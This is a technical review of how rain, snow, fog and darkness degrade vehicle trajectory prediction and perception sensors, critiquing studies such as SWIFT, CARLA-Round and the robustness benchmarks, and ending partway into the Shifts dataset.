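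Friction also limits speed on curves. A car going round a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$, so its speed can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu g r}$. For a 50 m radius, that is 67 km/h at a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.7 and 36 km/h at 0.2. A forecast of a car taking this bend at 50 km/h is reasonable on a dry road, but on snow the car would slide off the predicted path.

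A predictor with friction as an input would avoid these mistakes, but friction is hard to measure. At a steady speed, tyres need little grip and roll much the same on ice as on asphalt. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) therefore uses only the moments when the tyres slip enough for the grip limit to be estimated, and fits a smooth curve to estimate friction along the rest of the route. The method works on recordings after the drive, and Ojala tested it in simulation. Connected cars could share the resulting maps with vehicles that drive the route later.

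*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) treats it as an open question whether ordinary cruising data can reveal the road surface. According to the paper, emergency-braking systems assume dry-road friction to avoid false alarms. Prediction has the further difficulty that another car's braking distance also depends on its tyres, which a self-driving car can't inspect.

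### What the simulated roundabout can prove

CARLA-Round, the simulated roundabout of Zhou and colleagues, contains 449 trajectories, of which 314 are for training. The most accurate of the three models they trained, which combines a recurrent network with a graph of neighbouring vehicles, had these errors in each kind of weather:

| Weather | Speed cut set by the researchers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
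| Clear noon | 0% | 0.28 m |
| Clear sunset | 5% | 0.29 m |
| Wet road at noon | 8% | 0.31 m |
| Light rain | 12% | 0.34 m |
| Hard rain | 20% | 0.42 m |

Traffic density mattered more, since the error doubled between the sparsest traffic (300 vehicles an hour) and the densest (1,500).

Prediction error rises with each further reduction in speed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that severe weather fundamentally changes driving patterns, while mild weather has little effect. But they programmed the changes in driving themselves, so the experiment can only measure how much harder prediction becomes if drivers respond as the researchers assumed.

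Slower cars cover less ground, so a speed cut by itself should reduce errors in metres. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because of how they combined their settings. In their simulation, aggressive drivers go 20% faster than normal ones and cautious drivers 30% slower, and the weather cut is subtracted from the same percentage. Speeds therefore range from 70% to 120% of normal at clear noon and from 50% to 100% in hard rain, which raises the ratio of the fastest to the slowest from 1.7 to 2. On real roads, the spread of speeds tends to narrow as traffic slows, so a simulation that reproduced this might find a smaller effect of rain.

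The results are also uncertain because the test set has only 68 trajectories, or about 14 for each weather average. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, the figure for the sparsest traffic comes from about five. A difference of 0.01 m between noon and sunset is meaningless with samples this small, though the rise in error in hard rain and its doubling with traffic density are harder to dismiss. The finding that density matters more than weather also depends on the ranges that Zhou and colleagues chose, which covered nearly the full range of traffic for such a roundabout but left out snow, ice and fog.

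They trained their model on all five kinds of weather, so its errors reflect how hard each condition is to predict, not how a model performs in unfamiliar weather. They also tested it on rounD, a set of real roundabout recordings made by drone in Germany. Its average error was 0.312 m, compared with 0.187 m for a model trained on rounD. This is some evidence that the simulated motion is generally realistic, but it can't confirm the weather effects, because the rounD annotations cover only how vehicles move.

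### How SWIFT uses a weather label

In *SWIFT*, Xia, Nino and colleagues built a model that infers the weather from camera images and uses it to predict trajectories. They started from Trajectron++ without its map, and kept the LSTMs that encode each road user's past motion and the influence of its neighbours.

SWIFT adds a further LSTM that processes the recent camera frames. Another handles the same frames after an edge detector has reduced them to outlines, which show the shapes of lanes and vehicles. A classification layer then takes the features from the ordinary frames and assigns a probability to each of four conditions: sunny, rainy, snowy and night. The resulting weather label, $w$, enters the forecast in two places:

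$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z=1}^{25} p(y\mid x,z,w)\,p(z\mid x,w)$$

Here $x$ is the observed situation, $y$ is the future path, and $z$ is one of 25 learned categories of intention, such as turning left or going straight. The factor $p(z\mid x,w)$ lets the weather change which intentions are likely. For example, snow on a side street can make a turn into it less probable. The factor $p(y\mid x,z,w)$ lets the weather change how a driver carries out an intention, for example by turning more slowly. The decoder then computes the path from acceleration and steering, as Trajectron++ does.

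During training, the model receives the true weather for each scene and a penalty when its classifier misidentifies the weather. It therefore needs weather labels and enough examples of each condition to learn its effect.

Xia and colleagues tested it on Ithaca365, a dataset of repeated drives along one 15 km route through countryside, a highway, a town and a university campus. They used eight drives in each of the four conditions, training on three-quarters of each drive and testing on the rest. The fixed route removes the link between weather and place that makes nuScenes hard to interpret, though traffic could still differ between drives.

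The table compares SWIFT with two predictors that have no weather input, Trajectron++ and the transformer AgentFormer. None of the three had a map. The figures are average and final errors in metres for four-second forecasts.

| Condition | SWIFT | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.666 / 1.981 | 0.889 / 2.843 | 0.882 / 2.779 |
| Night | 0.722 / 2.144 | 0.935 / 2.943 | 0.919 / 2.825 |
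| Rainy | 0.759 / 2.235 | 1.002 / 3.109 | 0.987 / 3.005 |
| Snowy | 0.765 / 2.222 | 0.993 / 2.769 | 0.984 / 2.967 |

SWIFT is the most accurate of the three models in every condition, and its average error in snow is lower than that of the other two in sunshine. But it isn't clearly more stable, because the average error grows by about 0.10 m from sunny to snowy scenes for all three models. That is a 15% increase for SWIFT and 12% for the others.

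Xia and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they use a different baseline. They compare the error in rain and snow with the average over all conditions. SWIFT's error is about 3% higher than its average, the smallest increase of any model they tested. But that average includes the rainy and snowy scenes, so a comparison with sunny scenes measures the effect of bad weather more directly.

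An ablation that adds one component at a time gives better evidence about the weather label. With camera features but no weather classifier, the model had an average error of 0.925 m and a final error of 2.657 m at four seconds. Adding the classifier and its label cut the average error by 17%, to 0.771 m, and the final error by 10%, to 2.392 m. All the components together cut the average error from 0.956 to 0.741 m, and the classifier and its label account for more than two-thirds of that reduction.

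Knowledge of the weather may not account for all of this large gain. Training the network to recognise weather also changes its camera features, which might make them more useful for other reasons. Testing a version with the classifier but without the label in the decoder would separate the two effects. Xia and colleagues also don't break the ablation down by condition. If the label helps because drivers behave differently in snow, most of the gain should appear in snowy scenes. But the 0.10 m gap between sunny and snowy scenes is as large for SWIFT as for models with no label, so the benefit seems to be spread across all conditions.

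The gain also varies with forecast length, at 14% for two seconds, 9% for three and 17% for four. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so part of this may be chance. Each condition has only eight drives, all on one route, so a label such as "night" could reflect something else those drives had in common, such as light traffic. Xia and colleagues expected drivers to slow down at night, but the Swedish measurements give little support for that in clear weather.

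### Friction, snowfall and other inputs

The idea of giving predictors weather as an input predates SWIFT's experiments on the road, but for some time researchers lacked the data to test it. In 2020, Wirthmüller and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, argued that predictors should receive "external conditions", meaning slowly changing facts that apply to every vehicle in a scene, such as weather, time of day and country. The dataset they used, highD, contains about 45,000 km of driving on German motorways. It was recorded by drones, which need good flying weather and clear visibility, so it includes no driving in rain, in snow or at night. Traffic density was the only external condition they could test properly.

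Later work has used more specific inputs than a weather label. The method of Sun and colleagues takes the friction coefficient, visibility and snowfall level at each second, together with a minute of one car following another. A neural network turns these into the parameters of a standard equation for car-following. One version is the Intelligent Driver Model, which gives the following car's acceleration as

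$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{\Delta x}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_0$ the speed the driver would like, $\Delta x$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The desired gap $s^*$ depends on a minimum distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$, the maximum acceleration $a$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$. The exponent $\delta$ controls how acceleration tapers off near $v_0$. The car slows when the real gap is much shorter than the desired one.

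In this design, snow changes quantities with a clear meaning. On the snowy data, the network estimated a time gap of 2.13 seconds and a comfortable braking rate of 1.46 m/s². A genetic algorithm, a common way to fit such equations, gave 1.52 seconds and 2.21 m/s² on the same data. At 50 km/h, the network's longer time gap alone adds over 8 m to the simulated driver's target following distance. The network's version also reproduced the real gaps more accurately, with a typical error of 4.35 m, compared with 5.63 m for the genetic algorithm.

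This comparison can't show that the friction and visibility inputs caused the improvement, because the two methods differ in much more than their inputs. The method with weather inputs also fits its parameters to driving that has already happened, whereas a predictor has to forecast future driving. Even with the extra inputs, its typical speed error was 45% higher in heavy snow than in light snow (3.89 km/h against 2.68 km/h).

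*Trajectory Prediction for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Han, Lü and colleagues, 2026) combines deep learning with recognising turning manoeuvres. Turns are a sensible place to look for an effect of weather, because low friction limits how fast a driver can take a turn and how late they can brake for it.

*SceneFactory* (2026) tests friction as an input to a driving policy, which controls simulated cars instead of predicting their motion. One version of the policy received weather information and did 10% of its training on wet roads, while the other trained only on dry roads. On a moderately wet road, with a friction of 0.86, the two versions succeeded about equally often (77.9% and 78.0%).

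The versions differed in the deceleration a car would have needed to avoid a crash. On the wet road, the average peak was 27.8 m/s² for the weather-aware policy and 58.7 m/s² for the other. Tyres on that road can supply only 8.4 m/s², so the figures describe near-collisions that no braking could have prevented. They don't measure how hard the cars braked, although the paper presents the difference as gentler braking. The weather-aware policy also did better on the dry road, at 37.1 against 50.2 m/s². Because it had different training as well as an extra input, the experiment doesn't show how much the input contributed.

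### Wrong labels and unfamiliar weather

A wrong weather label can be worse than none, especially if it indicates rare weather. In the earlier example of an amber light, 80% of drivers carry on when the road is dry and 30% when it is snowy, and a model with no weather input always forecasts 77.5%. If a snowy road is labelled dry, a model that uses the label forecasts 50 percentage points too high, compared with 47.5 points too high for the model without it. If a dry road is labelled snowy, the forecast is 50 points too low, compared with only 2.5 points too low without the label.

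SWIFT's classifier correctly labeled 98% of sunny scenes, 98% of night scenes, 94% of snowy scenes and 91% of rainy scenes. Xia and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in rain to light rain and sleet. These rates come from a dataset with equal numbers of drives in each condition. Suppose instead that 5% of scenes are snowy and the rest sunny, and that the classifier only confuses these two conditions with each other. Out of 1,000 scenes, it would correctly label 47 as snowy and wrongly label 19 sunny ones as snowy, so 29% of its snow labels would be false.

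Even then, the label would be useful. In the amber-light example, it would reduce the average forecast error from 4.75 percentage points to about 1.1. The remaining error would come from a few scenes where the model was badly wrong. A decoder that used the classifier's full set of probabilities and had learned how common each condition is locally could make an intermediate forecast when the condition was unclear.

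A correct weather label can still be too coarse. Sun and colleagues class snow as light when friction is above 0.4 and as heavy when it is below 0.2. The braking distance from 50 km/h is under 25 m in light snow and over 49 m in heavy snow, but both would have the label "snowy" in SWIFT. The weather also doesn't always match the state of the road, which can stay icy under a clear sky. In the Swedish data, road temperature helped to explain drivers' speeds in rain and snow, so drivers may be allowing for the road surface as well as the weather.

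SWIFT's four categories don't allow for combinations either. A snowy night has to be labeled as snow or night, although speeds on unlit Swedish roads dropped by 6.4 km/h in snow after dark and 2.5 km/h in snow by day. Xia and colleagues point out that the design could include mixed categories, but their data had too few examples. Driving under the same label may also differ by region. Speeds on the Heilongjiang highway dropped by 38% in snow, far more than in Sweden, so a model that learned how people drive in snow in one region could overcorrect in another.

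Weather outside the four categories is harder to handle because the classifier's probabilities always add up to one, so it has to treat fog as some mixture of sun, rain, snow and night. A forecast for the wrong condition may then look as confident as usual. How a model copes with new weather is also hard to guess from its training data. *Beyond the Camera* (2026) describes a model that forecasts future camera images and lidar scans rather than vehicle paths. In light snow, which was absent from its training data, its lidar forecast was 1.34 m more accurate than assuming an unchanged scene. In fog, which made up 23 of the 35 training sequences, a version that used only lidar was 4.85 m less accurate than that assumption at two seconds.

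*A Fleet Learning Architecture for Enhanced Behavior Predictions during Challenging External Conditions* (Wirthmüller, Klimke and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which each car requests prediction parameters suited to the current conditions from a central server, and uses a basic set when it has no connection. The car could also use the basic set when the weather is uncertain or new, which would limit the error to roughly that of a model with no weather input.

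Their design also includes a "watchdog" that stores each forecast and compares it with the real position once the predicted moment arrives. If the error exceeds a threshold, the car sends the case and the weather at the time to the server as new training data. Their prototype used a sideways threshold of 0.2 m, compared with a typical error of about 0.11 m for three-second forecasts in earlier work. They tested it on just over an hour of motorway driving, with the test car predicting its own motion, and did not examine different weather. A run of large errors could show that the current parameters don't suit the conditions, but only after the car has driven for several seconds on the faulty forecasts.

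## How bad weather and darkness corrupt the predictor's inputs

Rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness can distort the tracks and the map that the predictor receives, even if everyone drives as they would on a clear day.

### What each sensor loses

A camera depends on light from the scene, so its images lose much of their contrast in fog, snow and darkness, as *Beyond the Camera* points out. Low sun can wash out part of an image, and water on the lens can blur it. *RAF* (2026), which presents a detector that combines cameras, lidar and radar, sorts the 58 sequences of the K-Radar dataset by how much the camera could see. The image is clear in 21 sequences, the weather hides part of it in 28, and snow, rain or fog hides every object in nine.

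Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, so they work in the dark, but bad weather can still obscure their images. *Beyond the Camera* tested its forecasts on 300 short clips, of which 15 from the ordinary camera and 20 from the thermal camera had too little contrast to show the scene. The thermal camera may have failed more often because the paper set a stricter contrast threshold for it.

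Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should make little difference to it. Its problem is that droplets and snowflakes scatter the laser pulses. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, imitate this by keeping a point at distance $d$ with probability

$$P(d)=e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $\alpha$ is larger in thicker weather. Suppose half the points survive at 50 m. An object 80 m away, which returns at most about 100 points in nuScenes, would keep only a third of them, while an object 3 m away would lose just 4%. Distant vehicles therefore disappear first.

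Droplets and flakes close to the sensor also reflect pulses back and create ghost points, and strong sunlight can add more false returns. *Beyond the Camera* tested a filter that removes snow returns but dropped it because it increased the error in every weather condition.

Fog affects radar less than it affects cameras or lidar. The nuScenes radars use waves about 4 mm long, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog scatters them very little. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) released three hours of annotated radar images, some from fog and snowfall, to encourage the use of radar where cameras and lidar can fail. But radar data is sparse. In nuScenes, an object 50 m away returns at most about ten radar points, which give little information about its shape or heading.

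Radar also stops working if ice covers it. The US Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) summarises its 2018 and 2019 track tests in Ohio of five production cars with driver assistance based on cameras and radar. With ice on the sensors, every car failed to work properly, and even modest amounts of slush on a heated radar could affect adaptive cruise control. In falling rain, some cars treated the rain as an obstacle and braked, sometimes harshly, while others stopped detecting the vehicle ahead and sped up. They usually corrected themselves soon afterwards. Light falling snow caused no difficulty.

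### Detection at night and in rain

The usual reference for how much rain and darkness affect a detector is a 2019 comparison on nuScenes. Caesar and colleagues scored three detectors on the night and rain scenes of the validation set and compared the results with those for the whole set. The table gives the relative change in mAP, the detection score.

| Detector | Sensor | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
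| PointPillars | Lidar | −36% | −6% |
| OFT | Camera | −55% | −10% |
| MonoDIS | Camera | −58% | +3% |

The average drop in rain is only 4%, but "rain" in nuScenes includes dry scenes with drops on the windscreen. The drop was also larger for stronger detectors. The three challenge entries that Guo and colleagues rescored lost 7% to 21% of their mAP in rain.

PointPillars's score drops 36% at night, although darkness shouldn't impair a lidar. Most of that drop probably comes from the small number of objects in the night scenes and the difficulty of annotating them, both of which Caesar and colleagues mention. If these causes lowered the camera methods' scores by the same proportion, darkness itself would account for a drop of about 30–34%, rather than the full 55–58%. This correction is rough because sparse scenes may affect the two kinds of detector differently.

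Detectors have improved a lot since then. The best entry in the 2019 challenge had an mAP of 52.8% on the nuScenes test set. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) report 72.5% in *SARFusion* for a detector that chooses, for each object, whether to rely on the camera, the lidar or both. It bases the choice on an estimate of the overall conditions and on the data around the object. They also tested it in simulated snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, but not in darkness. Without being retrained for each condition, it did better than the other camera-lidar methods in all four.

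These tests now commonly use simulated weather. *UniDA3D* (2026) generates night, haze and rain versions of all 6,019 nuScenes validation samples, so the traffic is the same in every condition. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) blocks parts of the camera and lidar data instead. According to that paper, researchers typically train and test detectors on clean data.

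*SAMFusion* (2025) uses real recordings from northern Europe, with 1,046 daytime and 895 night-time test samples. In its rain and snow examples, the established detector BEVFusion misses objects, and two others, MVXNet and DeepInteraction, report objects that aren't there. The errors are worse at twilight and at night. These are selected examples and don't give error rates. None of these papers repeats the 2019 comparison on real night and rain scenes from nuScenes, so it is unclear how much of the night-time drop remains.

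### From a bad detection to a bad forecast

A vehicle that the detector misses has no track, so the predictor makes no forecast for it. Forecasts for nearby vehicles are also less accurate, because a car braking behind the missed vehicle seems to be braking for no reason. Standard benchmarks don't count the missing forecast, since they supply the tracks and score only the vehicles that have them.

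Brief gaps in detection can matter even when the average detection rate is high. Lambertenghi and colleagues altered the live lidar data of a real car as it drove past parked vehicles at 20 km/h. On recorded data, the detector kept 91% of its usual detections in simulated rain, but the car failed the drive at all three strengths of rain. When they removed lidar points at random instead, the detector kept only 74%, yet the car completed every drive. In the runs without a failure, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m on average. But vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared from one frame to the next, and the researchers suspect that this flicker, which the average detection rate doesn't capture, caused many of the failures.

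A late detection leaves the predictor with a short history. If fog reduces the distance at which the system first detects an oncoming car from 80 m to 40 m, and the gap is closing at 20 m/s, the track is two seconds shorter. Tracks can also start late without fog. In the 2019 nuScenes tracking challenge, Caesar and colleagues found that the best entry took an average of 0.96 seconds to start a track, and that the longest gap in a track averaged 1.38 seconds. For a tracker based on PointPillars, the figures were 4.57 and 5.93 seconds. These averages include objects that the tracker never found, which are counted as missing for their whole duration. Models built for the Waymo data take one second of history as input, so a one-second delay can remove nearly all of it.

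### How a small heading error grows

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead at 10 m/s, and the predictor moves it forward along its measured heading at its measured speed. If the heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$ (in radians), the distance between the forecast and the true position after $t$ seconds is

$$e(t)=2vt\sin(\theta/2)\approx vt\theta$$

The table applies this to Caesar and colleagues' average errors for cars with PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses a camera. It treats each velocity error as an error in speed and includes only one kind of error at a time.

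| Error in the last observed state | After 1 s | After 3 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar position, 0.28 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Camera position, 0.61 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Lidar heading, 0.20 rad (11°) | 2.0 m | 6.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Camera heading, 0.07 rad (4°) | 0.7 m | 2.1 m | 3.5 m |
| Lidar speed, 0.24 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | 1.2 m |
| Camera speed, 1.78 m/s | 1.8 m | 5.3 m | 8.9 m |

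A heading error of 4° is hard to see by eye, but it pushes the forecast further sideways over time, whereas the position errors stay the same size. The forecast would be a miss by Argoverse 2's 2 m limit after about three seconds, and after five it is off by about the width of a lane.

The prediction error can be larger if the heading error builds up gradually. If the measured heading drifts by 0.07 radians over the last second, a predictor might treat the drift as a turn and continue it at the same rate. The predicted position would then be about 12 m off to the side after five seconds.

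These figures are averages over all conditions, and real predictors are more sophisticated. They use several past positions and a map, which makes them less likely to predict a path that leaves the lane. The lidar average may also be misleading, because a box that faces backwards counts as an error of 180°. If 6% of boxes faced backwards and the rest were perfect, the average error would still be about 0.2 radians.

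Speed estimates depend on several good measurements in a row. PointPillars' average velocity error across all object types fell from 1.21 m/s with one lidar sweep to 0.30 m/s with ten sweeps, which cover half a second. Heavy snow that removes most of a car's points from the earlier sweeps could therefore damage its speed estimate even if the latest sweep is good.

### Swapped identities and wrong lane lines

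When bounding boxes flicker or jump between frames, the tracker can swap the identities of two cars. If the cars are side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart and the tracker records ten positions per second, a swap at the last step makes each car appear to move sideways at 35 m/s. An earlier swap looks like a sudden lane change.

Some models avoid this problem by predicting motion without tracks. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compared models with and without tracking, using both artificial tracking noise and a real tracker. It concluded that careful tracking can considerably improve predictions, but that tracking can also hinder them.

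A map prepared in advance doesn't change with the weather, but some systems build their maps from sensor data as they drive, and these maps can be wrong when the sensors can't detect the road markings. In the USDOT tests, wet roads rarely stopped the cars from detecting the lane lines, but one car lost them under a very thin cover of snow. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested 31 map-building methods with damaged camera and lidar data and found that lost frames and missing lidar returns were difficult for all of them. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) extended the testing to 13 combinations of camera and lidar faults.

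One remedy is to add information that doesn't depend on the car's own sensors, such as the satellite images used in *ReSMap* (2026). With every camera switched off, ReSMap's maps scored 40.1 mAP, about the same as the camera-only method MapTracker with all its cameras working (40.3). ReSMap's best score in clean conditions was 54.9. But a satellite image can't show roadworks that began after it was taken, so the predictor may still receive lanes that no longer exist.

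### Testing predictors with missing and wrong inputs

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns that predictors trained on carefully cleaned tracks often struggle with real perception errors. The clearest measurements of this come from *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023), in which Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues tested four predictors on Waymo data. Two were simple models, a constant-velocity model and an LSTM without a map. The other two, MotionCNN and MultiPath++, also use the road layout and the surrounding traffic.

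They damaged the inputs by removing all road information, keeping only the most recent observation of the vehicle, or turning its last heading by 90°. Then they trained new versions of the models on the original data plus a damaged copy. The table gives the minADE in metres over eight seconds. Where there are two figures for damaged inputs, the second is for the retrained model.

| Model | Original data | No road information | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
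|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 → 9.37 | 23.45 → 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 → 1.59 | 3.96 → 1.75 | 18.74 → 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 → 1.81 | 2.49 → 2.40 | 20.70 → 1.31 |

The largest increase in error, 1,444.8%, is for MultiPath++ with the wrong heading. Before making a forecast, the model rotates the whole scene so that the target vehicle always faces the same way, which is a common preparation step. A 90° heading error therefore makes the road run across the vehicle's path instead of along it, a layout absent from the model's training data. The constant-velocity model is unaffected because it uses the measured velocity, not the heading.

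After retraining, the largest increase was 87.5%, for MultiPath++ with a single observation. Retraining hardly helped MultiPath++ with this fault, since the increase had been 85.8% before. The earlier maximum of 1,444.8%, also for MultiPath++, came from the wrong heading, and retraining removed that increase entirely. MotionCNN improved much more with a single observation and ended up more accurate than MultiPath++, which is odd because MultiPath++ receives the vehicle's speed and MotionCNN doesn't.

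Retraining can also reduce accuracy on undamaged data. MultiPath++ became 16% less accurate on such data after training with missing roads. Some individual forecasts improved when the inputs got worse, which Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues take as a sign that the models hadn't learned the true relationships in the data.

None of these tests reproduces measured weather. The researchers chose the three faults because they had seen similar ones when running their models in a test vehicle, and they name bad weather as one possible cause. They deliberately made the faults severe. A heading error of 90° is about eight times the average that PointPillars made on cars, so the 1,444.8% figure is not an estimate of the effect of rain. Retraining may also help less with real faults than this test suggests, because the headings in the training data were either unaltered or wrong by exactly 90°, and a network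 can learn to recognise and undo one fixed rotation. Errors that vary between 5° and 40° could be harder to correct. The researchers warn that training with known faults doesn't protect a model against faults nobody thought of.

### Passing uncertainty on to the predictor

Perception systems often produce some indication that a measurement is poor, but most predictors receive only the measurement. A predictor that also received an estimate of each input's reliability could give less weight to a doubtful lane line or position.

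*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (March 2026) gives the predictor uncertainty estimates for the map that a car builds from its cameras. Two output stages use features from different depths of the same image network. Each estimates the position of every map element and its class, such as lane divider or pedestrian crossing. If the two stages disagree about an element, the estimate is probably unreliable. The predictor receives the estimated position, the average class probabilities, and measures of how much the stages disagree on position and on class.

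The paper tested four map builders with two predictors on nuScenes, forecasting three seconds ahead from two seconds of history. In the best combination, which used the predictor HiVT, the method cut minADE from 0.379 to 0.343 m and the miss rate from 8.5% to 5.7%. An earlier method that also passed map uncertainty to the predictor had reached 0.373 m and 7.3%.

The gains are less consistent with the other predictor, DenseTNT. With one map builder, MapTRv2, its miss rate rose from 41.4% to 42.3%, while the earlier method had lowered it to 39.1%. The map's contents mattered far more. When MapTRv2 also supplied lane centre lines, DenseTNT's miss rate was 15.2% without any uncertainty information. The paper also overstates some of its improvements. For HiVT with the map builder StreamMapNet, it reports a miss rate 22% lower than the earlier method's, but the rates it lists, 8.6% and 8.0%, differ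 by less than 8%.

These results combine all the weather and lighting conditions in nuScenes, so they can't show whether the method helps more in rain or at night. It may not, because both output stages work from the same images. If snow hides a lane line, both may produce the same wrong map.

Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, apply the idea to tracks. Their predictor receives each past position as a bell curve instead of a point. The width of the curve depends on the detector's confidence and on how sure the tracker is that it has matched the right object. For candidate detections at positions $\mu_k$ with weights $w_k$ and individual uncertainties $\Sigma_k$, the total is

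$$\Sigma=\sum_k w_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

where $\mu$ is the weighted average position. Suppose two detections are 3 m apart and equally likely to be the right one. The predictor receives a position halfway between them, and the second term alone gives it a standard deviation of 1.5 m. If the weights are 90% and 10%, the position is 0.3 m from the likelier detection and the standard deviation falls to 0.9 m.

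The training noise is more realistic than in most work on this problem. Tracking errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, so the researchers add errors that drift instead of independent jitter. They base the size of these errors on a real tracker's. They also train the model to match the forecasts of a second model given the clean tracks.

The method improved accuracy with real tracker output, but the tests were on pedestrians, not vehicles. It also doesn't handle missing observations or recover from a swap that has already happened.

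### Predicting from a short history

A shorter track can increase prediction error both because it contains less information and because the model was trained on longer tracks. Xu and Fu's *Adapting to Length Shift* measured the two effects separately by testing the transformer AgentFormer on nuScenes. The standard model, trained on four observations, had an average error of 1.86 m for the best of five paths. When it was given only two observations, the error rose to 2.26 m. A model trained on two observations had an error of 2.02 m. About 0.16 m of the 0.40 m increase therefore came from the missing information and 0.24 m from the unfamiliar length.

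They trace the second part to two components of the transformer. One labels each observation with its place in the sequence, and these labels change when the sequence is shorter. The other rescales the network's internal values, and its learned settings suit only the sequence length used in training.

The proposed solution, FlexiLength, trains one network on short, medium and long versions of every track. Most of the weights are shared, but each length has its own sequence labels and rescaling. The network also learns to match its forecasts from the shorter versions to its forecast from the longest. In use, it selects the settings for the training length closest to the input's. With two observations, the error was 1.92 m, lower than that of the model trained only for that length. With all four, it was 1.83 m, slightly lower than the standard model's. The main drawback is longer training.

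This could help with vehicles that appear late out of fog or rain, but Xu and Fu shortened clean tracks without adding the noise a newly detected vehicle's track would probably have. They also didn't test tracks with only one observation, the case where retraining barely improved MultiPath++.

### Models that work from camera images

*GraphWorld* (2026) tests an end-to-end planner on nuScenes scenes with simulated snow, rain and fog. The planner's average collision rate was 0.08 on clean images and about twice that, 0.16–0.17, in the three kinds of weather. SparseDrive, an earlier planner, had higher rates in bad weather: 0.30 in snow, 0.31 in rain and 0.36 in fog. The test compares planned paths with recorded traffic, so the other vehicles never react to what the planner does.

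On real recordings, Li and colleagues found a modest effect of darkness. Their model's average error in forecasting its own car's path was 1.49 m by day and 1.62 m at night, and the final error rose from 7.86 m to 8.43 m. The true difference may be larger, because the model forecast human driving more accurately (1.20 m) than automated driving (1.76 m), and the dataset contains little automated driving at night. The night scenes may therefore contain more human driving, which would make them easier to forecast for a reason unrelated to light. Still, the measured 9% rise in average error is far smaller than the roughly 50% rise for VAD in highway work zones.

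Lambertenghi and colleagues let a camera-based model steer their test car while they altered the camera images. They began each test at the strongest of five levels of alteration and reduced the level after a failure. The table compares the average squared steering error on recorded images with the results of the road tests.

| Simulated condition | Error on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
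| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at all but the weakest level |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Failed at the three strongest levels |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Passed at the strongest level |
| Darkness | 0.56 | Failed at the strongest level only |
| Snow | 0.21 | Passed at the strongest level |

Tests on the recordings showed which two conditions were most damaging, but raindrops caused no failure even though they caused a larger error than darkness. Simulating fog was too slow for a live test, so its effect on the road is unknown. Retraining the model with altered images made it more robust to real raindrops, glare and dirt on the windscreen, without making it worse in normal conditions. The evidence for this is limited to three drives per condition on one 450 m street. The model only steers, at a fixed speed, so these tests don't show how well a camera-based model would predict the movement of other vehicles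 in the same weather.

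## The Shifts dataset and what it shows about weather

Every scene in Shifts has a weather tag, so the dataset is well suited to measuring how rain and snow affect prediction on real roads. But nearly all the published results come from a test that changes the city and the weather together. Malinin and colleagues published enough scene counts to work out how much of the rise in error could be due to weather.

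### What Yandex recorded

The Russian technology company Yandex collected the data over eight months with its fleet of self-driving cars. The dataset contains 600,000 scenes of ten seconds each, or 1,667 hours. About 85% of the scenes come from Moscow. The rest come from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Modiin and Tel Aviv in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States.

Rain is falling in 19,226 scenes, sleet in 17,282 and snow in 41,821. Together, these "wet" scenes last about 218 hours, compared with about an hour of rain in nuScenes. The remaining 521,671 scenes are "dry", which means only that nothing is falling. The dataset has no tag for the road surface, but 56% of its scenes are from winter (and none from spring), so some of the dry scenes probably show cars driving on snow or ice.

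Vehicles also have tags for ten kinds of manoeuvre, such as turning left, slowing down or standing still. These tags matter when comparing cities, because a parked car is much easier to predict than a turning one.

### The standard split

Malinin and colleagues divided the scenes into pools for training, development (tuning a model) and final testing. They defined a standard split that uses only part of each pool. Models train on dry Moscow scenes, and other dry Moscow scenes serve as the in-distribution test. The shifted development set comes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The shifted test set consists of every Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv scene in the test pool, whatever the weather.

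The table gives the number of scenes in each pool. Malinin and colleagues list totals by place, precipitation and part of the split, and the other figures come from subtracting these totals.

| Pool | Moscow, dry | Moscow, wet | Elsewhere, dry | Elsewhere, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 388,406 | 62,098 | 44,192 | 5,304 |
| Development | 27,036 | 3,469 | 17,763 | 1,732 |
| Final test | 26,865 | 3,669 | 17,409 | 2,057 |

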